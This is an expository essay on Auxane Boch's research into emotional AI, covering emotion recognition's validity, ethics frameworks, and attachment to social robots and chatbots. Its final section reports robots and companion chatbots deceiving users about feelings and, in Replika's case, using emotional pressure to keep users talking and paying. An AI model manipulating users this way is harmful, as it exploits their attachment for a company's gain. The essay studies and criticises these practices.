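# Auxane Boch on emotional AI and affective computing

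## Auxane Boch's work and the meaning of emotional AI

Auxane Boch is a cyberpsychologist who studies how people think, feel and behave around digital technology. She works at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where she is Associate Research Director of its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). Much of her writing is about machines that people talk to, such as chatbots and social robots (robots built to interact socially with people), and how they affect their users. Emotion is relevant to nearly all of this, since a machine may try to detect a user's mood, simulate a mood, or adjust its behaviour to the mood it detects. Boch mostly discusses these subjects in works on broader topics, many of them co-authored.

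In *WAILabs Psych Corner*, a post for the organisation Women in AI, Boch describes moving from a psychology degree at the Université Savoie Mont Blanc to a master's in cyberpsychology in Ireland, where she studied how video games can make people reflect on their attitudes to AI, and then to a doctorate at TUM. While she was a doctoral candidate, Université Laval's *Auxane Boch* listed her subject as the ethics of AI, and more specifically of social robots. Her work has since widened to include AI agents, video games and virtual reality, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Dr. Auxane Boch*, a later professional profile that also lists her as coordinator of alignAI, an EU-funded doctoral network. She is also the public face of the institute's hub for projects and publications on psychology and AI, and the only contact named on its page, IEAI's *Psyche.AI*.

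### Affective computing and emotional AI

Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, defined affective computing in the 1990s as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, date its breakthrough to around 2010, when facial recognition had advanced and wearable sensors could track heart rate and skin resistance. They define it in more detail as taking physiological measurements and relating them to emotions through pattern recognition, in order to detect, model, simulate or stimulate those emotions.

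Picard's looser definition covers chatbots that guess a user's mood from the wording of a message. The detailed definition, read strictly, excludes them because they measure nothing physiological. Yet Tuschling and Weber-Guskar themselves treat emotional chatbots as one of the field's major current challenges.

Emotional AI is the part of this field that uses AI to detect, simulate or respond to human emotion. A system can do all three without feeling anything. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar point out that researchers in affective computing have modelled the functions of emotions, such as their links to action and evaluation, but have not so far tried to make machines feel them.

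A care robot shows how the functions work together. *CASIE*, a research project on robots for health care, aims for roughly such a robot, one that recognises emotion across several languages and channels, takes it into account in its decisions and adapts its behaviour. Suppose this robot approaches a patient who is due for leg exercises.

- **Detecting.** A camera records the patient's face. Software compares the position of the brows and mouth with labelled examples and outputs "sad", probably with a confidence score.
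- **Simulating.** The robot tilts its head, lowers its voice and tells the patient that it is sorry to see them like this.
- **Responding.** The robot puts off the exercises and offers to call the patient's daughter.

A machine can do some of these without the others. A car that detects anger in the driver's face and responds by limiting its speed does not simulate emotion. A toy dog that whimpers whenever its owner puts it down simulates emotion but does not detect it.

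They can also fail separately, which is the main reason to distinguish them. The patient may have been concentrating, in which case the label was false and caused the missed exercises. Or the label may be right, but the patient may come to believe that the robot really is sorry. This is emotional deception, leading a user to believe that a machine has feelings it does not have, and better cameras would not prevent it. Or the robot may read the patient correctly and deceive nobody, but press the patient during a low moment to consent to something they would refuse on a better day. An argument against one of these failures does not necessarily apply to the others, and people who talk loosely about "emotional AI" often overlook this.

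Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human, and it gives the tilted head its effect. A patient who comes to regard the robot as a friend has a parasocial, or one-sided, relationship with it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses a narrower category, the emotion recognition system, which is a system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. That category covers the camera and the label but not the sympathetic voice.

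### Interactive and interactional systems

Boch (2025) sorts technologies by how they engage people and does not organise her work around emotional AI. Her doctoral dissertation, *From Pixels to Principles*, which TUM accepted in June 2025, distinguishes interactive from interactional systems. Interactive systems, such as video games and virtual reality, let users manipulate a digital environment in real time. Interactional systems, such as chatbots, large language models and social robots, exist for communication between people and machines, and they simulate human or animal-like conversation. The distinction matters to her because the psychological processes differ, with games affecting players largely through immersion and chatbots affecting users largely through social contact. The two kinds of system can merge, as when AI drives the characters a player meets in a game.

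Boch's terms vary somewhat in scope. Her dissertation calls both groups "interactional technologies". In a lecture described in IEAI's *From Insight to Impact*, "interactional systems" also includes games and virtual reality, and her post for Women in AI adds recommender systems, which don't hold conversations. The narrow sense, technology built to communicate with people, is more useful for questions about emotion.

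Interactional systems and emotional AI overlap only partly. Software that scores job applicants' facial expressions from a recorded video is emotional AI, but it doesn't interact with the applicants. A chatbot that gives out library opening hours is interactional but may have no emotional function. Boch's concepts best fit systems that belong to both categories, which talk to people in ways that involve emotion. They fit covert emotion detection less well, because people who don't know that a system is analyzing them aren't interacting with it.

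### What Boch finds missing from the ethics frameworks

The dissertation opens with moral panics. Boch recalls how commentators blamed violent video games for school shootings, and cites a journalist's report that only 4 of 33 school shooters studied between 1980 and 2014 were fans of video games. She argues that AI invites the same kind of panic, especially where nobody has properly defined or understood psychological harm. She therefore makes the case for studying AI's psychological effects without claiming that they are bad. In the lecture she called interactional systems a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for something that is both remedy and poison.

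Her central claim is that the leading ethics frameworks for AI contain too little about how the technology affects people's thinking, feelings and social lives. Boch goes through four of them:

- The principles of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, stress fairness, human rights and transparency. Boch wants more on how AI shapes cognition and emotional responses, since people's sense of fairness and trust depends on both.
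- The Global Initiative of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, stresses well-being and accountability. Boch finds too little there on how algorithms can steer a person's decisions.
- AI4People, a European initiative, has five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The last of these, in Boch's view, needs research on how people actually interpret an AI system's decisions.
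- The EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI promote ethical design, but Boch thinks they should examine psychological well-being more closely, above all for chatbots and social robots.

She has a similar complaint about human–computer interaction and human–robot interaction, the research fields closest to design. She writes that both tend to favour technical design and short-term outcomes over the person and the society around the machine.

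The criticism is least fair to the IEEE. *Affective Computing*, a chapter drafted by a committee of the same initiative for an earlier edition of its guidance, is entirely about emotion. The committee recommended that robots nudge people only with their explicit consent, that designers who want a machine to deceive first justify it to an outside authority, and that machines built for intimacy not isolate their users from other people. It also warned that synthetic emotions could lead to "over-bonding, guilt, and above all, misplaced trust". Boch cites the initiative's 2024 web page for her reading of it and leaves out the chapter, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

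The pilot checklist in the EU guidelines also has developers ask whether a system encourages people to become attached to it and whether it clearly signals that its social interaction is simulated. An expert group presented the guidelines in April 2019, after a first draft that, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), drew more than 500 comments.

The question about attachment gives developers no threshold, questionnaire or time span, and the IEEE committee called for long-term studies with "different protocols and metrics" without specifying the metrics. Boch's claim therefore holds up better in a narrower form, that the frameworks mention psychological effects but give no means of measuring them. She comes close to this version when she argues that texts from UNESCO and the World Health Organization refer to psychological effects or harm without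 defining the harm precisely. In plain terms, psychological harm is damage to a person's emotional, cognitive or social functioning, but it is hard to decide how much damage counts and over what period.

### Where psychology should come in

Boch names four places where psychology should inform the frameworks. Applying them to the care robot makes them easier to judge, though this application is not hers.

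Boch puts well-being first and takes it to include both pleasure and a sense of purpose. An AI companion can provide company and personal support while displacing human relationships. A satisfaction survey after one session would measure the patient's pleasure but wouldn't show that a friend had stopped visiting. Boch adds that children and adolescents need secure relationships to develop, so the long-term effects of systems aimed at them need attention.

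Boch distinguishes autonomy from independence. People act autonomously when their choices fit their own values and are free of covert influence, and they can take advice and still be autonomous. A patient who does the exercises because the robot has explained their purpose is acting autonomously. This is much less clear if the patient does them to avoid disappointing the robot, even though the exercises are the same and equally good for the leg.

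Her argument about understandability has the most practical force because it challenges the standard remedy, transparency. She argues that transparency alone is not enough, because explanations have to match what people know and how much they can take in, and too much detail can erode trust. She suggests simplified models that let users predict what a system will do, and explanations that users can explore for themselves. A printed notice that the robot's sympathy is simulated might meet a legal requirement, but a patient with dementia may forget it within hours.

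Boch's last heading is values and culture. Different cultures rank values differently, and she recommends value-sensitive design, a method for building the values of a system's users into the technology from the start. The dissertation is fairly abstract on this point, but the IEEE chapter gives concrete examples, such as eye contact, which is essential to conversation in some cultures and can cause misunderstanding in others.

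Boch bases these four points on existing psychological research, while the experiments in her dissertation address a narrower question. In two studies, she and her co-authors had people play chapters of *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player controls androids who face moral choices. The first study compared attitudes to AI before and after play, and the second added an encounter with an AI agent in virtual reality. Players formed stronger emotional connections with AI, became more open to it as a possible companion and were more willing to hold AI agents morally responsible. The paper reporting these studies was still under review when Boch submitted the dissertation. The results are evidence that a sympathetic story about machines can shift attitudes, but they provide little evidence about the effects of months of conversation with a real chatbot.

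Boch acknowledges the limits of her work. The frameworks she reviews are largely Western, and mainly European. Her case studies cover care robots, social robots and video games, which are only part of the range of AI products. She also calls for standard tools to measure psychological effects, the area where existing frameworks are weakest, but does not provide them.

Boch had already begun that work elsewhere. IEAI's *Psychology Impact Assessment for Interactional Systems* describes PSAIS, a project she leads to build a framework for assessing psychological effects across cultures. According to IEAI's hub page, the project began in 2024, the year before she submitted the dissertation. IEAI reports that a first phase of expert workshops in Europe, North America and Oceania has produced a preliminary version of the framework. Boch is also leading a systematic review of how the psychological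 effects of AI systems differ by gender, which she planned to submit for publication by the end of 2026.

### The works that carry her position

No single work sets out Boch's view of emotional AI. IEAI publishes a series of research briefs, short reviews for a general audience, and that would be the natural place for one. The IEAI hub page lists briefs on social robots, mental health care, pandemic surveillance and virtual environments, but none on emotional AI alone. IEAI's *Research Briefs* groups the series under six topics, from mobility to healthcare, and emotional AI is not one of them. A reader has to piece the position together from several works, of which these matter most:

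- **2020 or 2021:** *A Robotic New Hope* (2021), on social robots. Research brief; the hub dates it to 2020.
- **2022:** *Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, on culture and context in emotion detection. Journal article, co-authored.
- **2023:** *Beyond the Metal Flesh*, on care robots. Journal article, co-authored.
- **2023:** *Minds and Machines*, on AI in mental health care. Research brief.
- **2024:** *Human-Robot Dynamics*, on the psychology and ethics of social robots. Journal article, co-authored.
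- **2025:** *The Playful Path to Progress*, on the future of social robots. Conference paper, co-authored.
- **2025:** *The Engineered Illusion*, on deception by AI. Essay, by Boch alone.
- **2025:** *From Pixels to Principles*. Dissertation by Boch, built around four co-authored papers.
- **2026:** *Affective Computing and Emotion Recognition* and *AI and Parasocial Relationships*. Encyclopedia entries.

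The hub lists titles without authors, so the list here gives authorship only where the dissertation or IEAI's *Academic Publications* supplies it. Authorship affects how much of a work can be attributed to Boch. She is the first author of the care robot paper and *Human-Robot Dynamics*, and the dissertation takes up the arguments of both. She is the last of five authors, who include Martha Teye, on the 2022 article about emotion detection, so its technical results are weaker evidence of what Boch thinks than the essay she wrote alone.

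## Whether machines can detect emotions

A care robot labels a patient "sad" by matching the patient's face with labelled examples, not by measuring sadness. The label is only as reliable as the matching and the labels on those examples.

### From signal to label

Recognition systems work from faces, voices, posture, text and bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance, according to IEEE's *Emotion recognition*. The steps are much the same for all of them:

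1. A sensor records the person. This may be a camera, a microphone, a wristband or just the text box of a chat.
2. Software reduces the recording to features, which are numbers that describe it. For a face these might be the positions of points around the eyes and mouth, for a voice the pitch and loudness, for a pulse the time between beats, and for text the choice of words.
3. A model trained on labelled examples compares the features with the patterns it has learned and gives each label on its list a score.
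4. The system outputs the label with the highest score. Some systems instead place the person on two scales, valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated the person is).

The scores usually add up to one, so some label always has the highest score. If the patient is concentrating and the software's seven labels don't include concentration, it will still pick one of the seven. A score of 0.9 for "sad" means that the recording resembles the "sad" examples far more than the others, not that the patient has a 90 per cent chance of being sad.

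Many researchers analyze faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into small muscle movements. Raised cheeks together with raised lip corners, for instance, have long served as cues to happiness, according to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026). But the system describes only movements, so researchers have to add emotion labels themselves. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a 2020 review of 55 studies of reactions to consumer products, found that they did so inconsistently.

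### Where the inference can fail

People mean different things by "detecting emotion". Greene distinguishes several aims in *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence*, a report for the Partnership on AI. A system might try to recognise a smile, the emotion someone means to convey, the impression an onlooker would form, or what the person actually feels. Software can recognise a smile correctly and still be wrong about what the person feels.

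*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, is the best-known challenge to reading feelings from faces. According to Greene, they questioned the science behind universal facial expressions and saw insurmountable difficulties in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. For example, inferring anger from a scowl requires that angry people usually scowl (reliability) and that people who scowl are usually angry (specificity). If either condition often fails, a system that detects scowls perfectly will still be poor at detecting anger.

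*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) tested the reliability and specificity of facial expressions of emotion. Actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 categories of emotion, and coders recorded the actors' facial movements. Researchers then used machine learning to look for facial expressions that went with particular emotions, and found moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. Actors are trying to show an emotion, which should make their faces easier to read than those of people who aren't. Still, posed photographs are only indirect evidence of what faces do when people really feel something.

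Jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude appear to lack a distinctive facial expression, and pride and shame show in the body, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*. The article also treats showing emotion as having both benefits and drawbacks, so a person may feel something strongly and have good reason not to show it. In *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) argue that researchers should study moving bodies in context and not just typical facial expressions.

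The older view, which *When You're Smiling* (2023) sets out, offers an explanation for much of this variation. It holds that each emotion has a core facial configuration, and that expressions vary because of other processes, such as suppressing an expression or following a culture's rules about display. The disagreement matters to engineers because, if the older view is right, more data and better models should make that configuration detectable. If Barrett and colleagues are right, the face alone carries no fixed signal for many emotions, so collecting more photographs will not help.

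When a training set uses actors, the labels record the emotions they were told to express. Photographs from the internet are usually labelled by strangers, who record their impressions. A model's accuracy score measures how closely it matches these labels, so even a perfect score shows only that it can reproduce the instructions or impressions. In a 2025 handbook chapter that otherwise discusses uses of emotion recognition in health, education and art, Salah and El Ali name the reliability of this "ground truth" as one of the technology's risks.

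Context also affects how people read a face. In the actors experiment, a separate group judged the faces both alone and alongside the scenarios, and their judgments changed with the scenario. A camera that crops the picture to the face loses that context.

### The 2022 paper on African faces and voices

Boch has co-authored one paper that builds an emotion detector, *Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Teye, Missah and colleagues, 2022). The paper aimed to make conversational AI work better in Black African societies, which earlier systems had largely neglected. Martha Teye was at the University of Stuttgart, and three of her co-authors were at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana.

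Boch's role in the article is unclear. In February 2022 Teye and the three Ghana-based researchers published it under their four names and thanked Boch in the acknowledgment for "her contributions", without describing them. In April, *Corrections to 'Evaluation of Conversational Agents'* (2022) added her as an omitted co-author, but it did not describe her role either.

For images, the team used FER-2013, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of faces, and added what they describe as 1,000 Ghanaian images. The counts they list for each emotion add up to 990, and 320 of those show disgust. For speech, they used four existing sets, including one from Toronto and one from Surrey in England. They list no Ghanaian speech, so the African data covers only faces.

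The software converted each picture to 48 by 48 grey pixels and located 68 landmarks on the face. A convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns, then sorted the faces into anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. A second network did the same for audio. A new algorithm, Audio-Frame Mean Expression, cut each video into clips of five to eight seconds and compared the three highest-scoring emotions from the face with the three highest from the audio.

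The system also uses this comparison to detect sarcasm. Teye and colleagues say that sarcasm shows up as emotions at opposite ends of Robert Plutchik's "wheel", a diagram that arranges emotions by similarity. Their pseudocode uses a cruder test, reporting sarcasm whenever the two lists of three emotions have none in common, however close the emotions are. Two networks that each picked three of the seven labels at random would produce such a mismatch 4 times in 35, or about 11 per cent of the time. The system can therefore report sarcasm when one network has simply made an error.

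The team's one worked example is about a second of a talk by the Nigerian writer Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie. The system labelled her face as happy and her words, "of course it was angry", as angry, so it reported sarcasm. But a speaker can smile at an audience and mean exactly what she says, and the team don't describe checking the result against Adichie's intention or viewers' judgement.

The main results compare the system before and after the new algorithm. For anger, for example, precision is the share of the system's "anger" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of angry items that it labeled as angry.

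| Emotion | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 83.18 → 93.18 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.83 → 0.83 |
| Disgust | 89.64 → 94.64 | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Fear | 85.83 → 85.83 | 0.87 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Happiness | 98.00 → 100 | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.98 → 0.94 |
| Sadness | 88.38 → 97.34 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.81 → 0.91 |
| Surprise | 87.34 → 98.38 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.93 |
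| Neutral | 86.01 → 95.80 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.79 → 0.89 |

These figures are inconsistent. Accuracy for anger rises by ten points while precision and recall stay the same. Happiness reaches 100 per cent accuracy, yet a recall of 0.94 means that the system missed 6 per cent of the happy items. The system also labelled 2,868 items happy when only 2,719 were, which is impossible with a precision of 1.0.

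Accuracy for a single emotion can make a system look better than it is, because it normally counts every item that the system correctly left out of the category. On this test set, a program that never output "anger" would score 86 per cent for anger. A fairer measure is the share of all items labelled correctly, which is about 88 per cent when calculated from the recall figures, weighted by the size of each category. Teye and colleagues give 95.7 per cent when they compare their system with others, most of which were tested on different data. More than a quarter of the system's "anger" labels were wrong, and it missed more than a quarter of the fear items.

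The bigger problem is that the team report no separate score for African faces, yet conclude that they designed a better model for predicting emotions in Black people. The test set has about 11,000 items. Even if it contained all the Ghanaian images and the system got every one wrong, overall accuracy could still reach 91 per cent. The paper makes a good case that African users need their own data and tests, but readers cannot tell from its numbers whether the system works for them.

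### What more recent work finds

The scores come from a small network trained on tiny greyscale images, so they offer little evidence about the systems of 2026. Engineers have since put more effort into combining signals. *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (Prégent, 2026) cites surveys reporting significant gains from combined systems in controlled conditions, but notes that accuracy often remains limited outside those conditions.

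Richer signals still have to be interpreted. In *Modeling affective and autonomic user states in immersive de-escalation training* (Mavridou et al., 2026), eleven Canadian police officers wore sensors for heart rate, skin conductance and the electrical activity of facial muscles while dealing with a virtual person in a mental health crisis. Their heart rates rose significantly during the scenario, and those who drew a weapon in the de-escalation version clustered more in the negative range of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is). The result is plausible but exploratory, given the small sample. A fast pulse shows that an officer is activated, but not whether the cause is fear, anger or concentration.

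Detecting emotion in text poses a similar problem, even though words can name feelings directly. The researcher Ryan Sangbaek Kim analysed 351,734 narratives and asked whether conclusions about emotion would hold if he measured it differently. His answer in *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) was "Not entirely". A bigger dataset does not help much if two reasonable measures of the same texts disagree.

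Boch returned to the subject in 2026 with an encyclopedia entry, *Affective Computing and Emotion Recognition*, which IEAI lists under AI and social robotics. Her earlier co-authored works should not be taken as her most recent statement on whether emotion recognition is valid.

### Culture, and people who read robots

Among those earlier works, Boch and Thomas's literature review in *Human-robot dynamics* discusses culture most fully, although most of the paper concerns attachment, deception and other effects of social robots. They treat culture as one factor in whether people accept a robot. Individualistic cultures tend to favour explicit communication and collectivist ones more implicit communication, and their gestures and other nonverbal cues also differ. In studies they cite, Korean and Chinese participants engaged more with service robots than German participants did, and found them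 more likeable and trustworthy.

Boch and Thomas also warn against treating culture as a fixed regional trait. For example, attitudes to care robots improved quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic because people saw the machines as sterile. This is a difficulty for any detector that adjusts for culture with one setting per country, though they are writing about acceptance and do not draw that conclusion.

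The finding closest to emotion recognition comes from a 2013 study by Trovato and colleagues. Boch and Thomas report that people in the study recognised a robot's emotional displays better when its facial expressions matched the nonverbal cues of their own culture. The study did not test whether robots can recognise people's emotions. A robot's designers know which emotion they meant its face to show, so researchers can mark an answer right or wrong, but there is no known correct answer to check against for a patient's face.

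The study gives reason to suspect that a model trained on one culture's expressions will misread another's, but only a test on people's faces could confirm it. Even for robots, the need for cultural tailoring is uncertain. *The effects of culture and context on perceptions of robotic facial expressions* suggests that the right context might make culture-neutral designs possible, and Boch and Thomas themselves accept that general tasks may not need customisation.

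### What better accuracy would and would not answer

Teye and colleagues treat poor recognition mainly as an engineering problem. They start from psychologist Paul Ekman's basic emotions, add local data and adjust the processing, and they recommend that conversational agents perceive and respond to emotion. Better accuracy would resolve their objection if developers measured it separately for people left out of earlier datasets.

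Barrett's objection is more fundamental because it concerns what the accuracy score measures. A system could agree with human labellers 99 per cent of the time and still misjudge feelings because the labellers misjudged them. To answer her, developers would need a better standard than strangers' impressions, such as people's own reports of what they feel, and evidence that the system stays accurate across situations. In the AI Act, EU lawmakers expressed similar doubts about reliability.

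The case for the technology rests more on usefulness. In *Emotionally Adaptive Support*, a narrative review of affective computing for mental health, Schuller (2025) argues that many digital tools lack the emotional sensitivity to engage people and treat them effectively, and that emotion recognition is a promising way to supply it. Greene likewise sees enormous potential if AI helps people understand and control their own emotions. Neither argument requires the machine to be right every time. If an app wrongly suggests that its user seems low, the user can correct it, whereas a job applicant may never learn that software scored them as hostile. An error rate that is tolerable in the app can therefore be indefensible in hiring. However, Schuller claims only that emotion recognition is promising, and a narrative review is weaker evidence of benefit than a trial.

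Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, asks what would happen if engineers built an "ideal" system that reliably infers inner states in real time and adjusts for individuals and cultures. She thinks such a system is compatible with Barrett's critique, which she reads as an attack on the idea that each emotion has a fixed biological signature. A system that combined many signals might still find enough regularity to tell anger from sadness. Barrett's doubts about pictures of faces, as Greene reports them, don't rule this out.

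Prégent argues that such a system would still do harm, because people use expressions to do things as well as to report what they feel. Someone who apologises may lower their gaze and soften their voice while still irritated, because they mean to make amends and expect the irritation to pass. If a device shows the other person that irritation, the apology may fail even though it was sincere. A nurse who hides worry to calm a patient would have the same trouble, as would a teacher who hides frustration from a struggling pupil. All of them rely on others not having full access to their feelings, and a more accurate device would reveal those feelings more reliably.

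Boch reasons from the view that an apology is sincere if the person endorses it and acts on it over time, whatever they feel when they make it. Even a good emotion detector measures only what the person feels at the time. She fears that employers and others would come to treat its output as proof of character, so that a manager would judge a nurse's anxiety and ignore how well the nurse reassured the patient. To prevent this, she wants regulators to keep such readings out of performance reviews and disciplinary decisions, and to ask how a system affects social life before they ask how accurate it is.

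Prégent considers two replies. The first is that customs would adapt, as they have to other losses of privacy. She answers that people might well develop new customs, but these could not serve the same purpose, since nobody could commit to forgiveness before fully feeling it. The second is that exposing feelings can protect people from manipulators. She accepts this for narrow, high-stakes settings with their own safeguards but objects to extending the practice to everyday life.

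The first answer is less secure than the second. People already forgive partners whose irritation they can see, which suggests an apology can still work when some of the speaker's feelings are visible. Her argument is strongest when someone with power over the speaker sees the reading and trusts it over the speaker's words. It is much weaker against a mood tracker whose results only the patient sees, and Prégent accepts that using the technology on oneself raises separate concerns.

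## Simulated emotion, attachment and manipulation

Prégent objects to machines that reveal feelings people would rather keep to themselves. Boch's work on social robots mostly deals with machines that display feelings they do not have.

Boch took up the subject early, in *A Robotic New Hope*, a brief she wrote with Lucaj and Corrigan. It introduces new robots for human-centred services and assesses the ethical questions raised by their design and governance. Boch and Thomas later cited the brief to support the point that the consequences of parasocial relationships with robots remain largely unknown. Their own paper reviews the psychology behind these relationships. Its explanation of why people bond with machines is much stronger than its account of how those bonds affect them over the years.

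### Why people treat machines as social beings

People anthropomorphise parts of nature as well as technologies, as Nyholm and colleagues (2023) note in *Social Robots and Society*. Boch and Thomas explain the habit partly through the "computers are social actors" theory, according to which people respond to a machine's social cues without thinking, using routines they have practised on each other all their lives, such as politeness and returning favours. On this account, someone can thank a robot while knowing that it is a machine.

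A robot's appearance affects how strongly people respond to it. In a 2009 web survey by Riek and colleagues, participants watched film clips whose protagonists ranged from mechanical-looking to human-like. Some clips showed people treating the protagonist cruelly, and others showed everyday activities. Participants rated their empathy, then imagined an earthquake in which they could save one of the robots. They felt more empathy for the human-like robots. However, the clips may have differed in more than the robots' looks, and participants risked nothing in the imaginary rescue.

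Darling and colleagues (2015) asked participants to observe a Hexbug Nano, a small robotic toy, and then hit it with a mallet. People hesitated significantly longer when the researchers had introduced the toy with a name and a backstory. Those who tend to feel more empathic concern hesitated more over the personified toy, and many participants said they worried about hurting it. A company could presumably get the same effect through marketing, without changing the product. But the experiment measured an immediate reaction, not a lasting bond.

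People seem to need conversation to form lasting bonds with robots. In a long-term study by de Graaf and colleagues (2015), users wanted two-way interaction most from a home robot, and they also wanted it to display thoughts and feelings. People who had used the humanoid robot Pepper for eight months to over three years were disappointed that talking to it resembled using a smart speaker. Boch and Thomas recommend language models such as ChatGPT as a remedy. Evidence that people lose interest in robots within weeks comes largely from machines that could barely converse, so it may not apply to current ones.

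### How attachment forms

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in 1956 to describe how audiences become attached to media figures, according to EBSCO's *Parasocial Interactions*. Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025 amid growing concern over love affairs with chatbots, as Maynard (2025) recounts in *Parasocial Relationships*. The term doesn't fit chatbots perfectly because, unlike a television presenter, a chatbot answers within seconds and asks questions back, so only the feeling is one-sided.

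Boch and Thomas argue that users can experience relationships with robots as authentic, and that users become more attached when a robot seems more autonomous and emotionally capable. This affection then produces trust that does not depend on evidence. Users may tell the robot things they would not usually share.

The paper also draws on attachment theory, which John Bowlby developed to explain how early care shapes later relationships. People who received consistent care tend to be secure. Those who received inconsistent care tend to be anxious–ambivalent, wanting closeness but mistrusting it. Those who received unresponsive care tend to be avoidant, keeping their distance from others.

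Dziergwa and colleagues (2018) had three people, one of each attachment style, live with a robot called EMYS for ten days. The secure participant used it most, enjoyed teaching it colours and felt that it understood emotions. The anxious participant grew angry at its technical faults and wanted it to greet them when they came home. The avoidant participant spent the least time with it and used it only for practical needs. Because there was only one person per style, these differences could be due to something other than attachment style.

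Pozharliev and colleagues (2021) provide somewhat better evidence. Customers with low attachment anxiety responded more negatively to a service robot than to a human employee, while those with high anxiety responded similarly to both.

Boch and Thomas use Rabb and colleagues' (2022) distinction between strong and weak attachment to robots. A strongly attached person seeks the robot out when distressed, often gets comfort from it and may suffer badly when they lose it. Weak attachment builds up through pleasant experiences or fills gaps left by closer relationships. Most people who are fond of a gadget are presumably weakly attached to it.

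Boch and Thomas also think there is a limit to how close such relationships can become. Social exchange theory treats a relationship as a sharing of resources, but a robot has no desires or resources of its own. Intimacy also grows as people reveal themselves to each other, but a robot has no experiences to reveal.

Research on chatbots casts doubt on how much that last point limits the user's feelings. The German science news service idw reports a study of closeness in which the AI disclosed more about itself. Kleinert, the lead author, suggested that people are more cautious with strangers at first, which could slow how quickly intimacy grows. When a chatbot describes a childhood fear, the disclosure is false, but the listener may feel closer anyway. The researchers warned that people may bond with AI without realising it.

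How this affects people over time is less clear. Andree Hartanto and colleagues reviewed the research on parasocial relationships with AI, and Singapore Management University's *Romancing AI love machine* summarises their findings. The benefits included emotional support and enjoyment, while the risks included emotional dependence, compulsive use and the displacement of human relationships. This list doesn't show how common each outcome is.

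*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 conversations that users had shared from social chatbots. It says earlier research focused on users' perceptions or on clinical settings. Transcripts are more reliable than users' memories as evidence of what people and chatbots write to each other. But they can't show whether a user saw less of their friends afterwards, and people who share their chats may not be typical.

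### Deception and manipulation

Boch and Thomas accept that deception by robots can be beneficial as well as harmful. It may be unintentional, when a robot's behaviour suggests abilities it lacks, or intentional, when someone sets out to create false expectations. A user who knows that a robot's sympathy is simulated, and enjoys it as an audience enjoys an actor's performance, is not emotionally deceived as they describe it.

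Boch and Thomas's main evidence is a 2020 study by van Maris and colleagues, in which older adults perceived an emotional robot as a social entity. Boch and Thomas take this as a sign that the deception worked to some extent. That conclusion is hasty because, according to the theory they start from, people treat machines socially without believing that the machines are people.

Participants in the study who perceived the robot as deceptive also found the interaction more pleasant, so noticing the pretence evidently did not spoil it for them. More attached participants were more susceptible to emotional deception and potentially more likely to trust the robot too much, so the people most likely to be hurt by a false belief may also be the easiest to mislead.

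Boch and Thomas are concerned about the harms that follow from the false belief. Users may expect too much of the robot, rely on it without using their own judgement, or put its welfare before their own or other people's. In this paper, deception is therefore mainly a question of consequences.

Manipulation is possible without attachment. In a laboratory study by Hanoch and colleagues (2021), participants took more risks when a robot encouraged them. Hou and colleagues (2023) put each participant in a group with a human and a robot, and made either the human or the robot the leader. Participants were more responsive to whichever was the leader, even though they had a more positive attitude to the human leader. Sakamoto and Ono (2006) found that a robot's behaviour could improve or damage people's impressions of each other. These effects are all short-term, and other research suggests that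 robots have less influence on people who already dislike them.

In an experiment closer to emotional AI, Cameron and colleagues (2021) showed 326 participants a guide robot that had made a mistake. Participants thought the robot was more capable if it identified the mistake and said how it would fix it. They found it likeable if it apologised, and only the apology increased their intention to use it. Boch and Thomas recommend apologies and other warm behaviour for this reason. But a robot that apologises is simulating regret, and in this experiment the simulation made people more inclined to use the robot without improving its performance.

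Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, report that Replika's commercial companion chatbots used emotional pressure to keep users talking and paying. This is more troubling than the guide robot's apology, which at least followed a real mistake, because it uses the user's bond with the chatbot to benefit the company at the user's expense.

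### Replacing people, and hitting robots

The third controversy is whether robots will dehumanise relationships. Boch and Thomas cite Sherry Turkle's worry that people may find robots less demanding than human partners and withdraw from friends and family. They also cite Darling's argument that people learn empathy partly through contact with others, so robots with unrealistic emotional responses could hinder that learning.

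The argument over sex robots is similar. They might help to treat sexual disorders or support disabled patients, or might encourage users to treat people as objects, and there is little evidence either way. Boch and Thomas say much of this debate is philosophical and needs data. In her dissertation, Boch uses British opposition to sex robots as another example in her discussion of moral panics.

Immanuel Kant thought that cruelty to animals could lead to cruelty to people. Darling extends this argument to violence towards lifelike robots and suggests laws against it, like those against animal cruelty. Boch and Thomas find support for the argument in social learning theory, which holds that people learn behaviour by watching others and seeing what earns praise or blame.

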